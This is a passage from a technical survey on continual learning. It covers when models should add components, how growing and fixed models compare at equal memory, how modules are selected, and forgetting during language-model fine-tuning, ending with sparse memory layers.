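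The learner needs to know each task's noise level, or at least an upper limit on it. If the best prediction layer has an error of 12%, a better representation might bring it down to 2%, or 12% might be the lowest error possible. The paper shows that for noisy linear regression, telling these two cases apart can take a number of examples proportional to √d, even when the difference in error is large. Cao and colleagues, like Pentina and Urner, avoid the problem by assuming that some rule predicts every label perfectly. A learner with real data would have to estimate the noise, and if its estimate is too low, it will keep adding or refitting for no benefit.

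### Growth as a matter of probability

Dirichlet-process methods treat the number of components as unknown and give some probability to a new one each time a task arrives. After n tasks, the prior probability that the next task needs a new component is

α/(n + α),

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. An existing component that has handled nⱼ tasks has a prior probability of nⱼ/(n + α). With α = 1, the probability of a new component is 0.1 after nine tasks and 0.01 after 99. On the prior alone, the learner would expect about 2.9 components after ten tasks and 7.5 after a thousand.

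The learner then multiplies each prior by the likelihood of the new data under that component. Suppose one component has six tasks and another has three, so their priors are 0.6 and 0.3, and the prior for a new component is 0.1. If the likelihoods of the new data are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.02, the new component ends up with a probability of about 62%, despite its low prior.

Wang, Chen and Dong (2022), in *A Dirichlet Process Mixture of Robust Task Models*, apply this idea to reinforcement learning for simulated robots. Each component is a task model, and a new one starts from weights trained in many randomly varied environments. The learner infers which component a batch of experience belongs to, so it doesn't need to be given the task identity. Wang and colleagues present this as an alternative to earlier expansion methods, which they criticise for relying on task boundaries and hand-designed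 rules.

The choices that a designer would make by hand are still there, however. Wang and colleagues measure likelihood with a normal distribution of fixed variance σ². The learner therefore prefers a new component to an existing one when

(squared error of the existing component) − (squared error of the new one) > 2σ² × ln(nⱼ/α),

with the errors summed over the batch. This is a threshold on the improvement in error, and σ² and α set its level. For a component with nine tasks and α = 1, the threshold is 4.4σ², and with 99 tasks it is 9.2σ². It rises slowly with experience, while the difference in summed error grows in proportion to the size of the batch. With large batches the prior hardly matters, and a sequence of very different tasks will produce a new component nearly every time.

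### Comparing new data with what each component knows

Ye and Bors (2025), in *Online Task-Free Continual Learning via Discrepancy Mechanism*, describe ODDL, a model for data that arrive in small batches without task information. Each of its components consists of a classifier and a variational autoencoder, a network that can generate images like those it trained on. One component, the evaluator, learns from a limited memory of recent data while the others stay frozen. When the memory is full, ODDL compares the evaluator with each frozen component.

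For the comparison, the learner measures the average disagreement between the two classifiers, once on images generated by the frozen component, which stand in for that component's lost training data, and once on the images in memory. The discrepancy is the absolute difference between the two averages. If the smallest discrepancy over all frozen components is at least λ, the learner freezes the evaluator as a new component, clears the memory and starts another evaluator. In one version, the new evaluator starts as a copy of the most similar existing component, to reuse what that component has learned. At test time, the learner chooses the component whose autoencoder scores the input as most typical.

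This measure can miss real differences. If the classifiers disagree by 0.8 on both the generated images and the images in memory, the discrepancy is zero, even though the two components give very different answers. The theory behind ODDL avoids this by taking the largest difference over all pairs of hypotheses in the class, but the algorithm checks only one pair. The theory also assumes a loss between 0 and 1, for which the discrepancy could never exceed 1. Ye and Bors set λ to 3.0 for one of their data sets, so the loss in their experiments must have a wider range, and their theoretical guarantees do not directly apply.

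They searched for λ between 0.1 and 4.0 and ended with a different value for each data set.

| Data set | Groups of labels in the stream | λ | Components at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 5 | 0.2 | 7 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.45 | 9 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 20 | 3.0 | 7 |

The stream with 20 groups ended with no more components than the streams with five, so the final number of components depends on the choice of λ as well as the variety of the data. On Split MNIST, raising λ to 0.8 left the basic version with only three components and much lower accuracy. A learner that receives its data once, in an unknown order, cannot search for a good λ beforehand.

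Ye and Bors acknowledge that ODDL will keep adding components if new kinds of data keep arriving, which may be impractical for some systems. They also expect some components to learn similar things, so they propose finding the two most similar components and deleting one. This would remove redundancy but would not limit growth when every component is different. In that case, the learner would need a rule for choosing which knowledge to discard.

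## Growing and fixed models compared at equal cost

A learner that adds a network for every task often scores better than one that keeps a single network and replays stored examples from old tasks. It also tends to use more memory, so comparing accuracy alone can favor it because of its size. Replay needs extra memory too, for the stored examples. These don't enlarge the network's hypothesis class, so Vogelstein and colleagues list total replay as having constant capacity but growing storage. However, the memory used for the examples could have held more weights, so the two approaches can be compared in bytes.

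### Networks and images in megabytes

*A Model or 603 Exemplars* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many CIFAR-100 photographs fit in the memory needed for one extra network. The network, ResNet32, has 463,504 weights of 4 bytes each, or 1,854,016 bytes (about 1.85 MB). A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel takes 3,072 bytes, so one extra network takes about as much memory as 603 stored photographs.

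A learner that stores 2,000 photographs (6.1 MB) and one network uses 8 MB. If it grows to one network for each of ten tasks, the total rises to 24.7 MB. With the same 24.7 MB, a learner that kept a single network could store 7,431 photographs, or 74 for each of the 100 labels instead of 20.

The number of photographs that take up as much memory as one network depends on the data. ImageNet photographs are much larger than those in CIFAR-100, and ResNet18, the network that Zhou and colleagues use for ImageNet, takes as much memory as 297 of them. The photographs that one network displaces make up only about 0.2% of the training set on a 100-label subset of ImageNet, compared with 1.2% on CIFAR-100, so giving them up should matter less on the ImageNet subset. Storing each weight in 2 bytes would halve the number of photographs a network displaces, and compressing the photographs would raise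 it.

Giving replay and a growing model the same final memory slightly favours replay if the score is averaged over the whole sequence, because replay has all of its memory available from the start. After the first of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, a store for 7,431 images can hold all 5,000 training images seen so far, while the growing model has built only one of the ten networks counted in its memory budget.

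### Results at matched memory

Zhou and colleagues compared three replay methods, which store photographs, with two methods whose networks grow. All five had to choose among all the labels seen so far without knowing the task. The smallest memory budget was enough for one standard network and its stored photographs, and the largest was enough for DER, which adds a network per task. At smaller budgets, DER used smaller networks so that all ten would fit. At larger ones, the replay methods stored extra photographs.

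The average accuracy of iCaRL, a replay method, rose from 62% to 70% when it was given photographs that took up as much memory as DER's extra networks. The table gives accuracy per megabyte on CIFAR-100. Every method in a column has the same budget, so the figures rank those methods by accuracy.

| Method | Use of extra memory | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | Photographs | 7.68 | 2.97 |
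| iCaRL | Photographs | 8.32 | 3.00 |
| WA | Photographs | 8.57 | 2.95 |
| DER | A network per task | 7.05 | 2.97 |
| MEMO | A few layers per task, and photographs | 7.18 | 3.06 |

At the smallest budget, DER's accuracy was about 18% lower than that of WA, the best replay method. At the largest budget, all five methods were within 4% of each other, and DER tied with simple replay. The original DER paper had reported a lead of 10% or more. Zhou and colleagues conclude that with plenty of memory, storing networks has slightly more potential than storing examples.

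Growth did better on the ImageNet subset than on CIFAR-100. Zhou and colleagues summarise each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against memory. On the ImageNet subset, DER scored 699 and WA scored 666, while on CIFAR-100 DER was just behind both WA and iCaRL. The difference fits the exchange rates, since a network displaces a much smaller share of the ImageNet data.

A designer can also use memory for a larger fixed network. Zhou and colleagues replaced ResNet32 with deeper networks in the replay methods. With a large total memory budget, this worked better than storing more photographs, but at about half that budget they found no consistent pattern. Part of a growing model's advantage over a small fixed one may therefore come from its final size, and a designer who knew the budget could have started with a larger network.

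Zhou and colleagues' own method, MEMO, expands only the layers that seem to need it. They trained ten networks in sequence and found that the layers near the input computed very similar features in all of them, while the layers near the output differed. MEMO shares the lower layers, adds a new copy of the last block for each task, and uses the memory this saves to store photographs. It came first on seven of their eight measures across the two data sets. The exception was accuracy per megabyte at the smallest budget on CIFAR-100, where all three replay methods beat it.

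The experiments compare models with equal memory but unequal computation. DER passes every image through all its networks, so after ten tasks a prediction takes about ten times as much computation as it would with one network of the same size. Storing more photographs instead adds computation during training, though this can be less than it seems if the learner doesn't start again each time. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, a network that began with 50 labels and then received ten further groups of five took less total computation than retraining from scratch for every group, and the saving grew as the groups accumulated.

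### Separate models as a baseline

*Model Zoo* (Ramesh and Chaudhari, 2021) uses an isolated learner as a baseline, which trains a separate small model for each task and shares nothing between them. The learner was tested on Split-miniImageNet, a sequence of photograph-classification tasks, and was given the task identity. With only one pass through each task's data, isolated networks of 120,000 weights beat existing continual learning methods by more than 10%. They also trained faster, replayed no earlier data and used a comparable amount of memory in total.

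Larger isolated networks, with 3.6 million weights each, did poorly after one pass but outperformed the existing methods when trained for longer. Some of the methods compared may therefore have scored badly because of undertraining rather than forgetting.

Ramesh and Chaudhari explain the advantage of separation with a theorem about competition between tasks. It bounds the excess risk on one task when a model trains on that task together with others. The first part of the bound is the excess risk of each task's best hypothesis on that one task, averaged over all the tasks. The second is an estimation term, which usually shrinks as more tasks supply more data.

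Suppose the best hypotheses for tasks 1 to 4 have excess risks on task 1 of 0, 2, 4 and 30 percentage points. If the learner adds the tasks in that order, the first part of the bound is 0, 1, 2 and 9 points. Suppose also that the estimation term falls from 10 points to 6, 4 and then 3. The totals are then 10, 7, 6 and 12 points, so the bound for task 1 is lowest when it shares a model with tasks 2 and 3 but not task 4.

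As with approximation and estimation error, a richer hypothesis class reduces the first part but increases the second, so the theorem doesn't settle whether to use one larger model or several small ones. It also gives only an upper limit on the error, and a higher limit doesn't prove that sharing does harm. To test whether it does, Ramesh and Chaudhari trained networks jointly on different numbers of CIFAR-100 tasks. Accuracy on one task, man-made outdoor objects, benefited from training with 11 tasks, dropped sharply when the twelfth was added, improved with the fourteenth and dropped again with the seventeenth. Tasks can therefore interfere even when a network learns them together rather than in sequence.

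Model Zoo adds a small network for each new task and trains it on that task along with past tasks on which the existing networks do badly. It makes predictions for a task by averaging the outputs of all the networks trained on it. Model Zoo was about 10% more accurate than isolated networks, each trained on a single task, whether training made one pass over the data or many. Its accuracy on old tasks also rose as new ones arrived.

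This gain required access to all the old data. A network of 120,000 weights takes 0.48 MB, about as much as 23 colour photographs of 84 by 84 pixels. Storing 50,000 such photographs would take about 1.06 GB, as much as about 2,200 of the small networks. At this scale, nearly all the memory goes to the replay store rather than the added networks.

### Transfer with and without growth

Vogelstein and colleagues compared their expanding method with 16 others, five of which also grow, using the same network architecture throughout. They measured transfer as the logarithm of learning efficiency, so a positive value means data from other tasks helped. On CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks, only their method and Model Zoo had positive forward and backward transfer on every task. Progressive networks had similar forward transfer but no backward transfer. On recordings of spoken digits, only Vogelstein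 and colleagues' method transferred in both directions. It also did best on 50 food-recognition tasks with 60 training images per label, but on those tasks they compared it only with Model Zoo and Learning without Forgetting.

Like their method, total replay keeps every example, but it showed no positive backward transfer, so storing the old data was not enough to produce this result. Total replay trains one shared network, whereas their method adds an encoder for each task.

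To test how much depends on growth, Vogelstein and colleagues limited their method to four encoders on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks and made each one small enough that the total number of parameters was similar to that of the fixed-size methods. Forward and backward transfer stayed positive, while every fixed-size method in the comparison had negative backward transfer. In this experiment, continued growth improved accuracy but was not needed for positive transfer.

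This comparison matched the number of parameters but not total memory. The learner needs examples of the earlier tasks until it has built its fourth encoder. At 500 images per task, the images from four tasks take up 6.1 MB, and some of the methods it beat store no images. As with the forests, some of the measured transfer may also come from the learner's greater size, because the single-task baseline has only one encoder.

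Another experiment raises the same doubt. Vogelstein and colleagues shuffled the labels in every task after the first, and their method still improved on the first task as it learned the others. They present this as robustness to unhelpful tasks. If the shuffling only renamed the classes, the later tasks could still have taught useful features. But if it assigned labels to images at random, much of the improvement probably came from having more encoders.

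Model Zoo's growth made it impractical on CORe50, a collection of object images divided into 110 tasks for the experiment. It could not be run on a computer with 64 GB of memory. The paper's own method, limited to 20 encoders, stayed above 90% accuracy on every task. Learning without forgetting, which keeps one network, fell to 20% on the first several tasks, no better than guessing among five labels.

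Pretraining also reduces how much later tasks can improve performance on earlier ones. When Vogelstein and colleagues started from pretrained encoders, accuracy and forward transfer improved, but backward transfer fell. An encoder that already has good features for an old task has less to gain from a new one.

### Sharing and separating in robots and industry

*Boosting-inspired online learning with transfer for railway maintenance* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 0.93 across domains for a method that shares information between them, compared with 0.54 for an isolated model. But the isolated model trains only on current data, so the comparison doesn't show how well a permanent collection of separate models would do. The method normally replays the five domains on which it does worst, and replaying ten could stop it from improving on earlier domains. Competition between tasks, as in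 Ramesh and Chaudhari's experiments, may explain this.

*Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several methods, most of which store the parameters learned on each task separately. These methods forget nothing, but they cannot improve on old tasks later. Two other methods did not store the parameters and could in theory have achieved such improvement, called backward transfer. Both forgot a considerable amount and neither improved on any earlier task, so separation was no disadvantage against them in that experiment.

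Separating contexts can also help when the same measurement means different things at different times. *Continual Growth of Autonomous Robots through Independent and Parallel Large-Small Model Collaboration* (2026) describes a robot system that chooses its training material by context and can reactivate an archived classifier when old conditions return. Its accuracy during operation was 65.73%, 5.36 points higher than without separating contexts. During the test, it deployed three new classifiers and reactivated an old one. According to the paper, the two versions did not use equal resources, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not that it is the better use of resources.

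A trained network can sometimes also serve as a store of its training data. The Munich Center for Machine Learning describes ReCL, a framework that reconstructs old training data from a trained network's weights and replays it. Gradient descent tends to settle on solutions that separate the labels by a wide margin, and ReCL uses the information these solutions retain about the training examples. The researchers tested ReCL on public data and on a predictive-maintenance problem at the engineering company Bosch. Reconstructing examples instead of storing them separately saves memory but requires more computation.

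Matched comparisons are still uncommon. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing methods on the same task sequences and with equal storage. It cites LIBERO, a robot benchmark on which sequential fine-tuning had better forward transfer than lifelong-learning methods but retained less of what it had learned. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for visual inspection in factories, lists standard computation and memory budgets as future work.

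*Two Routes to the Middle* (2026) controls for storage in one respect, by comparing ways of distributing the same number of task-specific parts among the layers of pretrained image networks. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, its method for choosing the layers changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +1.20 percentage points compared with filling the lower layers first. With two of the three kinds of pretraining, accuracy was still 1.7 to 3.9 points below that of the full method, BiLoRA. These figures come from three runs each, and the paper does not claim that they are statistically significant. They suggest that good placement can recover some, but not all, of the accuracy lost with a smaller storage budget.

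### Choosing the right module

Most of the favourable results for separate modules depend on knowing the task identity. Both Model Zoo and the method of Vogelstein and colleagues receive it with every test input. Without it, a learner has to choose which module to use, and in class-incremental learning a mistaken choice makes the correct label impossible to predict.

*A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) divides the problem into prediction within a task and recognition of the task. For an input x, the probability of label j in task k is

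P(label j, task k | x) = P(label j | x, task k) × P(task k | x).

Suppose a learner is right 95% of the time when it is told the task, and correctly identifies the task itself 70% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%. If they are related, the accuracy can be anywhere between 65% and 70%. Even perfect modules would not raise it above 70%, because the learner would still choose the wrong module 30% of the time.

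The learner can compare labels across tasks without first choosing a task. Suppose it gives task A a probability of 0.55 and task B 0.45. Module A divides its probability equally between two labels, and module B gives one of its labels 0.9. Multiplying the task and label probabilities gives each of A's labels a score of 0.275 and B's top label 0.405, so the learner should choose B's label even though A is the more likely task. This works only if the probabilities are reliable.

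A learner can get worse at recognizing which module to use as modules accumulate, even if each one is frozen. Suppose each wrong module has a 3% chance of scoring higher than the right one, independently of the others. The learner then chooses correctly 76% of the time with ten modules but only 5% of the time with a hundred. Real modules don't err independently, so the decline would probably be slower. But accuracy on the first task can fall even though the weights of its module haven't changed, and the standard measure would count this as forgetting.

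A simple way to choose a module is to run them all and take the most confident. *Exemplar-Free Continual Transformer with Convolutions* (2023) argues that this works badly because the usual training objective rewards high confidence, and networks often stay confident on inputs unlike anything they have seen. The paper proposes giving each module several altered versions of the same image and averaging its predictions. A module's predictions should be consistent for images from its own task but vary for unfamiliar ones, making the average less confident. This significantly improved task recognition but required more computation for each prediction.

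*Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) lists results for four earlier methods that guess which task an image belongs to, tested on one image at a time. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, their accuracies were 11.8%, 22.4%, 33.5% and 45.2%, while iCaRL, which uses a single network and stored examples, reached 51.4%. A learner with a perfect module for each task would score 10% if it picked a module at random.

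Three of the four methods were designed for batches in which every image comes from the same task, which makes the task much easier to recognize. If a learner can tell two tasks apart 70% of the time from one image, a majority vote over 11 independent images is right about 92% of the time.

A robot can often use its recent history in the same way, because its situation usually lasts for a while. *SPIRE* (2026) reports on a controller that went through four situations and then returned to the first, with no signal when the situation changed. It assigned each situation to a separate context. In the second, third and fourth situations, 96.4% of its transactions were in the matching context, and when the first situation returned, 98.3% were in the original one. So a learner can sometimes infer the task, but a system that classifies isolated photographs has no such history to use.

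### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A module must detect when an input does not belong to its task, which is called out-of-distribution detection. The 2022 theoretical study proved that good within-task prediction and good out-of-distribution detection are together necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental learning. Kim and colleagues then asked whether class-incremental learning is learnable, meaning that, given enough data, some algorithm can bring its error as close as desired to the lowest possible for the hypothesis class.

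They first prove that learning each task well is not enough, even if the learner forgets nothing. Training modules separately does not make their scores comparable. Suppose module 1 gives its two labels scores of 10 and 9, and module 2 gives its labels scores of 2 and 1. Each module may rank its own labels correctly on its own task, but a learner that takes the highest score overall will choose a label from module 1 even for images from task 2.

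Their main theorem shows that the combined problem is learnable if each module also learns to reject inputs from elsewhere. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Learning a new task does not damage the modules for old ones.
- The inputs of different tasks do not overlap, and the learner knows where one task ends and the next begins during training.
- Detection of unfamiliar inputs is itself learnable, which earlier work had proved only under certain conditions.
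- The hypothesis class is rich enough to solve all the tasks and reject everything else without error.

Because the last assumption is that the hypothesis class is already large enough, the theorem does not show that expansion is needed. The guarantee also weakens as tasks accumulate. If all tasks are equally common, the bound on the combined error is the bound for a single task multiplied by the number of tasks. With a bound of 1% per task, the combined bound is 10% for ten tasks and 100% for a hundred, which guarantees nothing.

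Kim and colleagues built a method, ROW, on this theory. It protects part of a shared network for each task and gives the task two output layers, one to choose the label and one to detect unfamiliar inputs. Stored images from other tasks serve as examples of unfamiliar inputs. All the methods started from the same network, pretrained on ImageNet without the 389 categories that resembled those in the tests. The table shows final accuracy with CIFAR-100 divided into ten or twenty tasks.

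| Method | Stored images | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT (protected parts, no trained detector) | 0 | 68.99% | 61.83% |
| iCaRL (single network with replay) | 2,000 | 68.90% | 69.15% |
| MORE (protected parts, trained on stored images to reject other tasks) | 2,000 | 70.23% | 70.53% |
| ROW | 2,000 | 74.72% | 74.60% |

HAT and ROW use the same protection against forgetting, but when the same labels arrived in twenty tasks instead of ten, HAT lost 7 points while ROW lost almost nothing. With only five labels per task, choosing within a task should have been easier, so HAT's loss probably came from choosing between tasks. ROW stores 2,000 images, which take up 6.1 MB, so its comparison with HAT is not at equal memory, though its comparisons with iCaRL and MORE are closer to equal.

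A learner can use the stored images to tell its own tasks apart, which is easier than rejecting every possible input from outside a task. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023) argues that ordinary detectors are not the best choice for recognising tasks because they ignore the information a continual learner has about its other tasks. It proposes a likelihood-ratio method, which compares how probable an input is under two alternatives instead of only checking whether the input looks typical of one task.

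All these methods assume that there are separate tasks to recognise. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that pushes boxes with unevenly distributed contents. The right way to push depends on the box's centre of mass, which the robot can infer from how the box moves. The possible positions of the centre of mass form a continuous range, so there are no natural boundaries for a detector of unfamiliar inputs to find. A separate module for each position would also divide up knowledge that nearby positions should share.

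## Language models that go on learning after pretraining

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when training adjusts its weights to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers usually train it further, and each new round can damage knowledge and skills from earlier rounds. These are hard to list because they include everything the model learned from the pretraining text.

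*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies continual learning methods by when the system learns, where it stores the new ability and what drives the update. Earlier researchers mostly assumed that a system would learn before deployment, store everything in its weights and update them by gradient descent on collected data. Language models allow more options. Developers can extend pretraining with new text, fine-tune the model in several later stages, or let the system change while people use it. The system can store a new ability in its weights, or in notes, skills and rules of interaction outside the network. The update can come from examples written by people or other models, from the model's own attempts, or from a method without gradients, such as rewriting the prompt.

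Learning during use counts as continual learning only if it lasts. A model that writes 50 answers to a question and picks the best may do better on that question, but the system is unchanged when the next question arrives.

### Places to store a new ability

Whether the hypothesis class grows depends on where the new ability goes.

| Place | What changes | What the system can lose | Does the class grow? |
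|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Any weight | Any earlier ability | No |
| An adapter merged into the weights | The weights, in a limited number of directions | Any earlier ability | No |
| Separate adapters with a selector | A new adapter for each task | Access to the right adapter, if the selector errs | Yes |
| A memory layer of fixed size | A few memory slots | Whatever else used those slots | No |
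| The context window | The text in front of the model | Everything that leaves the window | No, for a given window length |
| An external store without a size limit | Notes, documents or skills | Entries that the system deletes or fails to find | For the whole system, but not for the network |

Fine-tuning all of a language model's weights does not change its hypothesis class, which its architecture defines. Hou and colleagues cite studies in which this kind of fine-tuning weakened reasoning, reading comprehension, instruction following and safety behaviour. In one of these studies, forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, the opposite of the trend in the pretrained image networks described earlier. Some of the measured loss may be recoverable. Another study they cite found that models had partly lost the ability to apply their knowledge to the old task,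 rather than the knowledge itself, and that freezing the lowest layers largely prevented this. When pretraining was extended, mixing in a small share of old text and using a suitable learning-rate schedule kept forgetting close to negligible in models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original ones stay frozen. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

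W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 2,048 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 32, W contains 4.2 million numbers, while B and A together contain 131,072, or about 3% as many. The product BA has the same shape as W, so a developer can add the two and discard the adapter. The result is a matrix that ordinary fine-tuning could also have reached. Merging 64 such adapters one after another could in principle turn W into any other matrix of its size, but the network's hypothesis class would still be the same.

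If the adapters stay separate, the system can apply a different function for each task, which expands the hypothesis class. This uses more memory, and 32 of the adapters in this example take up as much as W. The system also needs a selector, which can fail in the same ways as the module choice in the previous section. For contradictory tasks, separate adapters matter less in a language model than in an image classifier, because a prompt often identifies the task, as the extra input x₃ does in the two-weight model. A single network with enough capacity can then give different answers for different tasks.

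### Learning from the model's own answers

Two ways of fine-tuning the same model can differ greatly in how much it forgets. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers supplied to it. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, has the model write a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.

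Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested its older abilities on six general benchmarks. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can in simulation and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Because the training settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs. With reinforcement learning, scores on the older tasks hardly changed as performance on the new task improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

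To find out why, they looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one on inputs from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) × log(π₀(y) / π(y)), summed over all outputs y,

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model give to y. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and large when the fine-tuned model has almost ruled out answers that the original favoured.

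Most of the analysis used a small network and a task with many correct answers. The network had to label a handwritten digit as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the original network gives 60% to "4", 20% to "8" and 20% to "9". Reinforcement learning can raise both correct answers in proportion, to 74.25% and 24.75%, leaving 1% for "9". Supervised fine-tuning on labels that always use "8" for even digits might instead give 1% to "4", 98% to "8" and 1% to "9". Both resulting networks are right 99% of the time on this image, but the divergence is 0.43 in the first case and 2.74 in the second.

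The researchers measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned at the same time as the digits. A single curve based on the divergence fitted both methods and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which correct labels would change the small network's outputs least. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage came from the answers the network learned to give, not from the algorithm. On the chemistry questions, they separated the effects of two parts of reinforcement learning, training on the model's own answers and pushing the model away from wrong ones. A method that used only the model's own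 correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that used other models' answers, both right and wrong, behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct solution closest to the original model. The proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), and assumes that if a model can represent two functions, it can also represent any mixture of them. Neural networks do not generally satisfy this assumption.

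All these methods train within the same hypothesis class, so they differ in which of several solutions they reach. The two-weight model shows that divergence on the new task cannot fully explain forgetting. After task A, both (0, 1) and (0, 2) solve task B with exactly the same output, so they are equally far from the original model on the new task, but only (0, 1) damages task A. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why larger shifts on the new task disrupt old abilities, or whether the relation holds for the largest models.

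### Objections and conflicting results

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning forgets more than reinforcement learning. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach reran experiments from *Retaining by Doing* and from a later paper by Shenfeld's group, and traced much of the forgetting to the choice of settings. Researchers often choose the learning rate and batch size that give the highest score on the new task. In one experiment on tool use, lower values reduced the new-task score by 1.03 percentage points and reduced the loss on older abilities by 9.27 points. The tool-use test has only 97 examples, so 1.03 points amounts to one answer. In another experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B, carefully tuned supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

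In another experiment, a model was trained on science questions and then on tool use. With aggressive settings for the second task, it reached 64.26% on tool use but forgot much of the science. With gentler settings, it learned both. A method that trains on the model's own outputs was less sensitive to the settings, but it could also make the model forget a great deal for a small extra gain if nobody checked the older abilities.

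This weakens the claim that a model must learn from its own answers to avoid forgetting. It does not fully explain the results of *RL's Razor*, where Shenfeld and colleagues had already compared the best trade-offs across many settings. Forgetting also remains a problem in practice. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning lowered general-ability scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Performance also fell on problems that needed old and new skills together, such as solving a mathematics problem and writing the answer only in lowercase letters.

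Reinforcement learning can also cause severe forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier tests were too easy because the models might have seen similar data in pretraining. They assembled five tasks from data sets released between May and October 2025, covering medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. When models that handle images and text learned these tasks in turn, both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting.

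Many reinforcement-learning methods include a penalty on divergence from an earlier model, but they measure it on the current task. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, this penalty did not reduce forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. They argue that the divergence must be small on the old tasks, and that the new task is a good substitute only when the two are similar. They prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

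B × √(H × D / 2),

where B is the largest possible difference in reward, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and answers have up to 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 limits the loss to 0.1. A divergence of 0.02 gives a limit of 1, which guarantees nothing. Since old data are often unavailable, their own method penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, a relative of elastic weight consolidation. It reduced forgetting in models of three sizes.

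Other results support tracking changes in a model's behaviour, but not relying on a single measure of those changes. According to *CFA* (2026), forgetting after reinforcement learning was more closely related to changes in a model's outputs than to the size of the changes in its weights. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two training runs whose outputs had drifted by almost the same amount, 0.01093 and 0.01092. The supervised run kept 83% of its earlier performance, while the run that learned from a teacher's corrections to its own outputs kept 95%. That experiment was small and did not use KL divergence to measure drift, so it does not refute the relation in *RL's Razor*.

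The theoretical results also depend on each method's training target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) presents a model in which supervised training on new data alone gradually reduces the probability of the old behaviour to zero. If old examples make up 10% of the data, the best solution gives the old behaviour a probability of 10%. Reinforcement learning keeps the old behaviour without replay, but its target in this analysis includes that behaviour from the start. *Retaining by Doing* uses a simpler model with bell-shaped distributions, in which supervised training can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if the original model has only one peak, but causes more if it has several.

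A model can also forget during reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems. GRPO scores each answer against the average of its group, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong. The problems it learns from therefore change as it improves. To test the effect of this changing sequence, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, collected the successful answers from reinforcement-learning runs and used them for supervised training, once in their original order and once shuffled.

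Models forgot more with the original order than with a shuffled one in all six combinations of model and subject. For one model on mathematics, accuracy on each problem fell from its earlier best by an average of 7.9 points with the original order and 3.6 points with the shuffled one. The model could solve 51.9% of problems at least once in 64 attempts with the original order and 59.4% with the shuffled one. But the original order produced higher peaks on individual problems, and higher final accuracy in two of the six cases. Replaying earlier successes reduced forgetting in all six cases, although accuracy on a single attempt fell in three of them. Adding replay to reinforcement learning itself also helped.

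### Memory layers

A standard transformer layer uses all its feed-forward weights for every token, so changing them to learn one fact can affect every later output. A memory layer replaces those weights with a large table of slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, the layer computes a query and finds the slots whose keys match it best. It then adds up the values in those slots, weighted by how well their keys match, and does not use most of the table for any single prediction.

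Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used this structure to confine new facts to a few slots. They replaced the feed-forward part of one layer in a model with 1.3 billion parameters by a table of 1 million slots, of which each token uses 32 for each of four queries. Training every slot that a new fact uses still caused forgetting, because some slots help with grammar or general knowledge. They therefore scored each slot with a formula that search engines use to find distinctive words:

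score = (uses of this slot / uses of all slots) × log((N + 1) / (m + 1)).

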